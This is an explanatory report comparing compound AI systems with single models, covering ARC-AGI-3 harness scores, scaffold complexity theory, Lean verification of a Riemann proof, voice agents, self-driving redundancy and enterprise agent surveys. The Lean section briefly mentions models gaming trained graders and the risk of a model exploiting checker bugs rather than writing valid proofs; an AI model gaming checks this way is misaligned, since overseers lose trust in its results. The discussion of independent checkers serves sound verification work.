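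| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter raised the best score by 37 points and cost less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same pattern with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The old harness had made Sol work out each game from scratch at every move and had discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

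OpenAI attributes the difference to training, in which its models learn to think in private messages that stay in the conversation. ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex also run the models this way. If so, the adapter only restores something that the standard harness removes. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the drop in token use supports its account. Extra stages normally use more tokens, as Meta-Harness did, but the adapter used 49% fewer on the games that Astra solved both with and without it.

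In the bottom rows of the table, the adapter still gained 61 points with reasoning set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the compressed history must account for much of the benefit. In the standard harness, the model did worse with reasoning set to "low" than to "none". Perhaps at "low" its ideas go into private reasoning, which the harness deletes, while at "none" they have to go into its notes.

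ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it wants a common basis for comparing companies, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with only visible notes. That is reasonable to test, as long as nobody compares the two kinds of score directly. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did this too, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

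Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence for adding parts around the model. It scored 30.2% in the standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% when the model used that open-source toolkit with a command line, file search and the ability to run its own scripts. The program around the model saved each board to a file and logged every move. The model searched the log, wrote code to test its ideas, and left a list of actions for the program to carry out. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

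Those tools are external to the model, which could not have run a script without them. But the developers ran the test themselves, on what appears to be the public set of games, so the two Opus scores may not be directly comparable. It is also hard to tell how much of the result came from running code and how much from consulting a log. Astra got the same result using only its memory.

Scores without the help are rising as well. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it did so with the provider adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted that month in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also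 from November, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same minimal set-up. Losing their reasoning at every move therefore handicaps models less than it did a few months ago. Still, no builder would choose to impose that handicap, and avoiding it requires ordinary software to store the memory between calls.

### What a search program can compute that a model can't

These tests measure how much a harness helps but don't explain why such simple programs help. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) offer one explanation in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They prove that, if a widely held conjecture is true, a short program calling a model many times can solve problems that no model of a certain kind can solve alone.

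Their example is a map of points joined by one-way arrows. The task is to decide whether any route leads from a start *s* to a target *t*. The model in the harness does something trivial, which is to say whether an arrow runs from one given point to another. The program does the rest:

1. It puts *s* on a list of points to explore and marks it as seen.
2. It takes a point from the list and asks the model, for every other point, whether an arrow leads there.
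3. It marks each newly reached point as seen and adds it to the list.
4. It answers "yes" if *t* turns up and "no" if the list runs out.

Suppose arrows run from A to C, from C to D and from D to B, and the task is to get from A to B. The program reaches C, then D, then B, though no single answer from the model contains a route. For *N* points, the program sends the model at most *N*² questions and uses one bit per point to record which points it has seen. For a thousand points, that is at most a million easy questions and a thousand bits.

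Without the program, the model has to work from the whole map. Today's language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can compute only what circuits in the class TC⁰ can. These circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and they can include gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

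Finding a route belongs to NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little working memory if it can guess the right steps. It is among the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that a TC⁰ circuit for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find routes on maps of every size.

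Letting the model reason briefly doesn't help. Gai and colleagues allow it a number of reasoning symbols proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, *n*. For an input of a million bits and one symbol per doubling, that is about 20 symbols. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible texts. A circuit can check them all side by side, at the cost of two more layers:

number of texts = 2^(log₂ *n*) = *n*

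A model with short reasoning is still in TC⁰. The proof no longer applies at a thousand symbols, because there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many to check. A model that can write at length can keep the list of seen points in its own output. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 write at length, so the theorem doesn't cover them in normal use.

The theorem does not rule out larger models either, though for a different reason. It applies to one fixed design that must handle maps of any size. A big enough network can handle all maps up to a given size, and the proof does not cover a network whose number of layers grows with the map. The result therefore does not limit what future models can do on current tasks.

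Gai and colleagues also tested the idea on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its reasoning mode off. Their harness arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, 64 calls each attempted the problem, 16 more each wrote a new solution from four attempts, four combined the new solutions, and one gave the final answer. The 85-call tree solved 43.6% of the problems, while the model alone solved about 31%.

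They then tried to distil the harness into the model by training it on transcripts of successful runs, so that it would produce the attempts and the answer in one go. Its score levelled off near 36%, about two-fifths of the way from the bare model's score to the harness's. Retraining every parameter made little difference, but switching to a model with four billion parameters raised the score above the harness's.

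Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. On a box-pushing puzzle, student models with the same 680,000 parameters as the model in the harness never matched its performance, whatever the mix or amount of training data, but larger students approached it. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that wrote out 19 or more steps did as well without the harness as with it, but a model trained to write 18 did much worse without it.

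The theory fits these results, but there are other possible explanations. One is that a transcript of 85 attempts is very long and awkward to learn from. Another is that the students learned by imitation, whereas R1-Zero learned to check its own work through reinforcement learning, which Gai and colleagues didn't try.

A task that needs a search doesn't necessarily need a person to design it, and this distinction matters for the dispute over compound systems. A stronger model with a code interpreter can write the route-finding program itself. GPT-6 Astra did almost exactly this when ARC Prize tried it in a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver and then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. These programs still ran outside the network, but the model had written them itself.

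### The Riemann proof and the independent checker

A search program might move into a larger model, since only the correctness of the answer matters. A checker would lose some of its value if it moved there too, because it is useful partly for being separate from what it checks.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards the full problem, and that, by his account, Claude came up with a key idea for one of the later steps. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used at the 2024 olympiad, with no paper to explain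 them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

At the 2025 olympiad, proofs in plain English were enough because human graders could read a few pages per problem. Nobody can referee 250,000 pages, and Claude would repeat its own mistakes if asked to check its proof. Lean's central program, the kernel, instead tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether a person or a model wrote it.

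A "yes" from Lean still needs some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard from eight days earlier, sets out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's code:

1. **Does the formal statement mean what people think?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it lets all three numbers be zero. The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it.
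2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** A hidden change to a definition somewhere in 17 million lines could make an easier theorem look like the real one. Volunteers wrote the statement again in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that it matched.
4. **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?** Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, went through the exported file.

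*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that for years users had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and several turned up in the kernel and in rival checkers. This raised the worry that a model told to produce a proof might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a valid proof. Breitner has seen no agent do so unless asked to, but the worry is sound in principle, since DeepSeek's model had learned to game its trained graders.

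The other checkers need to be more independent than a second opinion would be. They should make different mistakes from the first, and the proof's author should have had no chance to practise on them. Breitner had only just finished con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, so the proof is unlikely to have been shaped around its weaknesses. Different checkers can still share a mistake if the logic they all implement is faulty, so con-leche comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can never accept a false result.

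All this checking took little effort compared with finding the proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that con-leche checked the 61.6 GB exported file in 3 minutes 15 seconds and that another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes. Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the test without trusting Anthropic, Alpöge or Claude.

The wider record also supports this, though it is short. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one have been retracted. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error. The same rate would produce only two or three retractions among the papers with code, so finding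 none could still be luck.

Lean code can also make a result look more thoroughly checked than it is. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. The problem gets worse in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. Lean can check the proof against those definitions, but someone who knows the mathematics still has to check that the definitions are right.

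## Voice assistants and self-driving cars, 2023 to 2026

A voice assistant has to respond within a second or two, before the caller wonders whether anyone is there, and a self-driving car has to react even faster. In both markets, companies sell some products made of separate components and others built around a single neural network.

### A phone call through a chain and through one model

Suppose the home insurer's customer phones about the burst pipe instead of writing. In a chain, a transcriber turns the caller's words into text, a language model reads the text, calls any tools it needs and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. (Voice engineers call this a cascade, a word also used for the unrelated practice of trying a cheap model before an expensive one.) A direct, or speech-to-speech, model takes in sound and produces sound. Hybrids pair a language model that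 accepts audio with a separate synthesiser.

A direct voice model still uses an outside tool to look up the policy, but it replaces two specialist models, which makes voice a good test of whether general models will take over specialists' work.

The chain loses whatever the transcript leaves out. A caller who says "yes, I suppose so" after a long pause may not have agreed, but the language model receives only the words. A simple chain also treats a short silence as the end of the caller's turn, so it may interrupt someone who has paused to find a policy number. Many direct models can listen while they speak, which should make interruptions easier to handle.

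In return, the company gets the exact text the language model received and can replace any of the three parts without changing the others. A program can transcribe a direct model's call afterwards, but because it processes the audio separately, its transcript may differ from what the model acted on.

### Where the seconds go

The caller's wait in a chain is roughly

wait = silence before the system responds + transcriber + language model + synthesiser

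Suppose these take 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 seconds, for a total of 1.5. If the model has to look up the policy first, the lookup might add 0.5 seconds and a second model call another 0.6, bringing the total to 2.6. Three seconds of reasoning before the answer would raise it to 5.6.

The component times are only illustrative, but the totals are close to measured ones. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chains on customer-service calls. When a reply needed a tool, the three most accurate chains took over five seconds on average, while the two with the best conversational scores took under 2.7 seconds.

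In this example the transcriber and synthesiser account for only 0.4 of the 5.6 seconds, so a direct model that reasoned for as long would still keep the caller waiting. But direct models can be very quick. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 0.90 seconds for OpenAI's direct model.

### Speech translation with the same language model

The fairest comparison of the two designs comes from translation. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems that turn speech in one language into text in another. Twelve were chains, six were language models that accept speech, and four were speech models that translate without a language model. The tests covered 13 language pairs and conditions such as background noise, stuttering and strong emotion.

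Chains were the most reliable overall, but the two best direct models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several conditions. A panel of five people scored one leading system of each type on 60 items in each of eight language pairs. The chain averaged 81.7 out of 100, the direct language model 80.4 and the speech model 78.3. The direct language model left something out ten times and the chain six times, but with counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

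Those systems used different language models, so the better design could have scored lower because its model was weaker. Papi and colleagues therefore also built chains around Qwen3, the language model from the same family as Qwen3-Omni. The scores come from an automatic quality measure, on which higher is better.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni, direct | Whisper transcriber + Qwen3 | Best of four chains with Qwen3 |
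|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT online videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The direct model beats the Whisper chain on all seven tests. Against the best chain for each test, it wins five and loses two, and every gap is below two points. At a gap of two points, human judges would agree with the ranking about 90% of the time. A builder who can choose a transcriber to suit the recordings therefore loses very little quality by using a chain. A poor choice lowers quality far more. A chain that used the transcriber Seamless had the best CoVoST2 scores but scored only 35.8 on the online videos.

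The direct models handled noisy audio better than systems that transcribed speech first. When a recording was unclear, transcribers often invented words, and the language model repeated or elaborated on these mistakes because it couldn't check them against the sound. The same loss of information hurt the old speech pipelines.

Chains discard tone of voice, yet they translated emotional speech more reliably than every direct model except Qwen3-Omni. Tone may matter less for translating words than for responding to an upset caller, a task these tests didn't measure.

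The direct design also did not always run faster or use less memory. Qwen3-Omni and the chains that used the large language model Aya were the slowest systems that Papi and colleagues timed, and used the most memory, while Voxtral was up to 33 times faster. The size of the language model seems to affect speed and memory use more than the number of stages does.

### Calls that require tools

In late 2025, *VoiceAgentBench* found that chains of a transcriber and a language model consistently beat direct speech models at using tools, especially at filling in the details of a request, such as a date or an account number. It attributes the lead to training, since the language models in the chains had been trained to use tools, whereas most speech models had been trained to understand audio. Developers can train speech models to use tools without changing the design, and some apparently did.

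By May 2026 the best direct model was about as accurate as the best chains. Bogavelli and colleagues had 12 systems handle 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, five times each, with another program playing the caller. A call passed on accuracy if the system completed the task, kept to the facts and the company's policy, and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passed on experience if the replies were well timed and brief and moved the conversation forward. These are five of the twelve:

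| System | Design | Tasks completed | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | Chain | 60.9% | 50.4% | 0.7% |
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash + Conversational v3 | Chain | 73.6% | 49.0% | 2.4% |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | Chain | 41.7% | 20.5% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 67.4% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Direct | 73.9% | 46.7% | 57% |

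The differences in accuracy between GPT-Realtime-1.5 and the two best chains are within the margin of error. The scoring exaggerates the very large gap in experience, because a call fails completely even if its timing falls only slightly short. On the 0-to-1 timing scale, the chains averaged between 0.28 and 0.58 and the direct models averaged about 0.82. Every system used its software's default rule for deciding when the caller had finished speaking, and a company could probably narrow the gap by tuning that rule.

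A direct design doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live passed the accuracy check in 29.2% of calls, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-Realtime-mini passed in 16.3%. Direct models also broke company policy in more conversations than chains did, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. They completed more conversations, which gave them more chances to break a rule.

When the simulated callers had a French accent, the chains completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while no direct model's accuracy fell significantly. When café noise was added to the accent, the chains lost 19 points and the direct models lost no more than five. The transcriber was usually the weakest part of the chain. Across the seven chains, the share of names, dates and codes transcribed correctly correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

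Word error rate barely reflects this problem. If a transcriber gets each character right 98% of the time, it gets a six-character booking code right only 88.6% of the time (0.98⁶). One wrong letter barely changes the error rate for the whole call, but it prevents the airline from finding the booking. *Talk2Agent* (2026) therefore scores transcribers on how much of the information needed for the task they preserve. On 32 hours of real speech, that score tracked task success considerably better than word error rate did.

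**The gap between speech and text.** Ray and colleagues gave direct voice models 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark on which Yang and Shi's teams of agents had done badly. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

A chain with GPT-5 should not be expected to score 85%, because it would have to work from an imperfect transcript. The caller would also have to wait while it reasoned. The voice models had nearly caught up with text models that don't reason, at least on a clear line, so much of the gap probably comes from reasoning time. The voice models also had trouble with timing, even though they heard everything directly. xAI's model had an interruption rate of 84%, and OpenAI's almost always reacted to speech that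 wasn't meant for it, such as a caller telling someone else in the room to hold on.

Newer direct models still fail often. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial ones on 144 scenarios, including guiding a pedestrian through a city. The best, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded 49.0% of the time on a single try. One system's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% depending on the subject, so an insurer would learn little from a score on airline calls. The test included no chains, and its tasks differed from Ray and colleagues', so it doesn't show how much direct models improved between March and August.

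### Why most voice agents are still chains

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), from the voice company Smallest AI, states that most voice agents are chains. It gives no count, and its benchmark tests the language models inside chains, so the company has some interest in the claim being true. The claim is still plausible, given what companies would give up by switching away from chains.

They would give up the choice of language model. *MTVA-Bench* tested seven models, and six of them chose the right tool about equally often, within 6.4 points of each other, but their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points. Most of the difference came from the details they filled in, the order of their actions, whether they followed the rules and what they told the caller. A company with a chain can switch to the language model that follows its rules best and keep the same voice, which it can't do with a direct model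 because one model handles both.

Companies that handle money or medical matters also have good reason to want the transcript. If a caller disputes what they agreed to, an engineer can compare the recording with the text the language model received to find out whether the mistake came from the transcriber or the language model.

Developers of direct systems are adding separate parts too. *Jarvis* (2026) puts a harness around a voice model, arguing that coordination "deserves a brain of its own". Qwen Audio Agent, one of the systems the paper uses for comparison, has separate software to manage and cancel tasks and to record what it has played to the caller. Removing the transcriber and synthesiser therefore doesn't necessarily leave one model doing everything.

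Chains have lost some of their advantages over single voice models since 2025. They no longer clearly lead in accuracy, and they do worse on timing, accents and noise. Their remaining advantages are that they produce a transcript and let developers change individual parts. Making a voice model more accurate wouldn't give it either advantage.

### Mobileye's case for a compound car

Self-driving cars must be much more reliable than voice assistants. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) borrowed the Berkeley term "compound AI systems" for the design used by their company, Mobileye. They updated their 2016 argument for separate modules by describing the choice of design as a trade-off between bias and variance.

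Bias here means error that comes from what a design can't represent. In a self-driving car with a compound design, one part turns the camera images into a "sensing state", a description of nearby vehicles, people, lanes and obstacles. Another part plans from that description. If the description can't include a cyclist's glance over one shoulder, the planner can't use it. Variance is error from learning the quirks of limited training data. An end-to-end network could in principle use the glance, but it needs far more examples to learn which details matter.

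Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that a network small enough to run on a car's computer also has some bias, and that a compound system can include a part that bypasses the sensing state.

Their strongest claims concern failure rates. Mobileye aims for ten million hours of driving between failures, where a failure means that a human driver would have to step in to prevent something serious. According to the post, Tesla's spring 2024 software drove about 300 miles, or roughly ten hours, between such interventions, about a millionth of the target. But this compares a competitor's record with Mobileye's goal, and doesn't show how close Mobileye's cars had come to that goal.

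The post also gives an example of why more data might not be enough. Suppose an end-to-end system fails once in a million hours, and its failures come from 1,000 different rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. A million cars each drive an hour a day, so the fleet has about one failure a day. Each time, engineers retrain the network and fix that situation for good. To reach ten million hours between failures, they have to remove 900 of the 1,000 situations, which would take around three years by the post's estimate.

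It would actually take longer on these assumptions, because failures become rarer as engineers fix them. With *n* situations left, the average wait for the next failure is 1,000/*n* days. Adding up the waits from 1,000 situations down to 101 gives

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or a little over six years. A fleet ten times larger would need less than eight months. So the argument depends heavily on the number of cars, and on the shape of the list of rare situations, which the post admits nobody knows. Separate modules also meet rare situations, so the example shows that the last improvements are slow, but not that modules avoid the problem.

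Some tasks in a self-driving car don't need learning. A car moving at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. Ordinary code calculates this correctly every time, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz see no reason to have a network learn it from examples. ChatGPT similarly uses a code interpreter for long multiplication.

### How far apart the designs are

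The two designs are more alike than their names suggest. An end-to-end network can have a second output that describes the car's surroundings, and training it to produce this description teaches it to recognise vehicles in general. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a tractor at the roadside. A network trained only to steer and brake learns little from tractors until one is directly ahead, which is rare, but a network that must also label vehicles learns from every tractor in view. They suspect that Tesla does something like this, because its cars display the surrounding traffic and because it bought 2,000 lidars, which measure distance with lasers and could supply accurate training labels.

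End-to-end systems also rely on rules written by people. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove recordings of this from the training data to keep the network from copying it. Engineers may find it harder to detect a mistake in a rule applied to the training data than in one written into the car's software.

Mobileye has moved from a modular design towards a mixed one. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes the design as a blend of flexible end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines a large learned model with separate checks. Mobileye classes Waymo as a compound system centred on lidar, and Tesla as an end-to-end system that uses only cameras. These are a competitor's labels, but the sensors do differ, and this matters for the safety figures.

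### Two subsystems that fail together

Mobileye's other reason for separate parts is redundancy. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* roughly calculates that people in the US have one accident with injuries for every 530,000 miles they drive, based on 3.2 trillion miles and about six million such accidents a year. At an average of 10 miles per hour, that is one in about 50,000 hours of driving.

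A self-driving car ten times better than human drivers would have one accident causing injury every 5.3 million miles. A fleet of 50,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would injure someone nearly every day. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, thinks no operator could bear that. In SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*, he argues that the cars should be 1,000 times better than human drivers, with about one such accident every 500 million miles.

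Proving that by driving would take billions of miles, so he proposes redundant systems, not just redundant sensors. With redundant sensors, one program merges all the data into a single picture, so a fault in that program affects everything. Redundant systems each build a complete picture, for example one from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and the car can act on a danger that either one detects.

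Suppose each system misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 10,000. Let *q* be that chance, and let *s* be the chance per hour of a cause that blinds both at once, such as a strange object that neither has learned to recognise. The chance that both fail in the same hour is approximately

*s* + (*q* − *s*)²

| Share of each system's failures with a common cause | Both fail once in |
|---|---|
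| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | 990,000 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

Two mediocre systems together beat the ten-million-hour target by a factor of ten if their errors are independent, but miss it by a factor of ten if just one failure in a hundred has a common cause. Making each system more precise in ordinary cases would then hardly help, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from cases where both fail for the same reason.

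As with the factor *c* in the 2016 argument, the shared portion is hard to measure. At one in a hundred, a tester would need about a million hours to see a single joint failure. (Counting by the hour is generous to shared causes in one respect and harsh in another: two independent failures in the same hour may be many minutes apart and do no harm, so truly independent systems would do even better than the table suggests.)

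Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each of two systems falsely detects an obstacle once in 100 hours, a car that brakes whenever either system detects one will brake needlessly about once in 50 hours. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the builder can't simply make the car brake at every warning.

This is a strong argument for having two systems, but not for dividing each one into many stages. Both could be end-to-end networks, provided they used different sensors and learned from different data. Two networks trained on the same camera recordings would probably share many mistakes, as the language models in Chen's tests did.

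An average failure rate also can't distinguish scattered accidents from the same mistake at the same junction every week, a difference people care about. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) does call the rate easy to grasp and measure. Mobileye says that engineers should be able to fix any repeatable mistake immediately without making the rest of the driving worse. That is easier when they can change one module. Retraining a whole network may fix the mistake but introduce another elsewhere, so an end-to-end developer has to repeat more of the testing.

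### Crashes by miles driven

The best independent evidence is a study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, the researchers excluded crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

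| Vehicles | Miles | Who published it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | 50 million | IIHS | Human drivers in the same four cities, police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | 270 million | Waymo | Human crash benchmarks, five metropolitan areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
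| Tesla robotaxis, unsupervised, to July 2026 | 380,000 | Tesla | No comparison group | "Zero notable incidents" |

The IIHS result varied by city: Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Waymo, since people don't report around half of all crashes and companies are more likely to report theirs.

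Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles as the independent study. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo's figures are easier to believe because they agree with the independent study, though Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

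*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI made the claim on an earnings call. Even if "notable" covered every crash that should be reported to police, the distance is too short to tell us much. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 380,000 miles would produce 1.5 crashes on average, and there would be a 21% chance of none. At Waymo's rate, the chance of none would be 61%. A record of no crashes over that distance is statistically compatible with a crash rate of nearly eight per million miles, about twice the human rate.

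Tesla also sells driving software that requires human supervision, and says cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The post counts 414 crashes off the highway in which airbags deployed between January and September 2026, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. More driving also raises these counts, but Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. City driving grew from 36% to 42% of the total, which would raise the crash rate even if the software were as good as before.

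**None of these figures isolates the effect of architecture.** Waymo has lidar and Tesla relies on cameras, so a difference in crashes could come from what the cars detect rather than how their software is organised. Waymo's cars drive in selected cities, while Tesla's supervised cars go wherever their owners take them. The supervising driver may prevent a crash that the software would have caused, or may pay less attention because the software usually drives well. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Isolating the effect of architecture would require running both designs with the same sensors on the same roads, without a supervising driver, for tens of millions of miles.

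## Compound systems in company use: reliability, upkeep and cost

Companies don't publish failure statistics for workplace software, so the best evidence on how businesses build AI products comes from asking their engineers. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot.

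### Fixed workflows and short runs

In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had set the order of the agent's tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares requests for health insurers to approve a treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do the tasks but can't skip or reorder any. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with strict automated checks.

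The last column below shows how far each share could be off by chance alone (a 95% interval) if the teams were a random sample.

| Finding | Share | Answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 80% | 20 | 58–92% |
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 | 56–79% |
| People check the results | 74% | 31 | 57–86% |
| Several models in one system | 59% | 22 | 39–77% |

Pan and colleagues did not choose the teams at random. They started with their professional contacts and worked outwards, and they advertised the survey at Berkeley events and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Matei Zaharia and Jared Quincy Davis, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the Berkeley essay that predicted compound systems would last a long time. Pan and colleagues present their numbers as evidence of how engineers think, not as estimates of how common each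 design is.

A bigger limitation for judging which design works better is that the study covers only agents that reached users, with no comparison group of projects that failed. If most abandoned agents also had fixed workflows, the 16 out of 20 figure would not be evidence in favour of fixed workflows.

The interviews do show that companies can replace specialist models with general ones and still keep fixed workflows. Fourteen of the 20 teams used general models without further training, but most of those models followed a sequence of steps that a person had written. In 2025, general models were replacing specialists faster than they were replacing fixed workflows.

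### Why teams gave up capability for control

The interviewed teams knew that their agents could do more with more freedom, but they limited that freedom because they couldn't be sure of the results. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

Testing is part of the difficulty. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. A coding agent can run a test suite within seconds, but the health insurance team learns of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's care. Without a quick test, someone has to read the output, and a person can check ten steps far more easily than fifty. Errors are also more likely to compound in long runs.

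Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One company's agent investigates outages and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change the live system. Another agent gets the same access rights as the employee using it. Over half of the surveyed systems served the company's own staff, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

The delay this control adds matters less than one might expect. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams reported that agents working at that speed were still ten times faster than people. A pause for approval matters much more during a phone call than in preparing a report that will be read the next morning.

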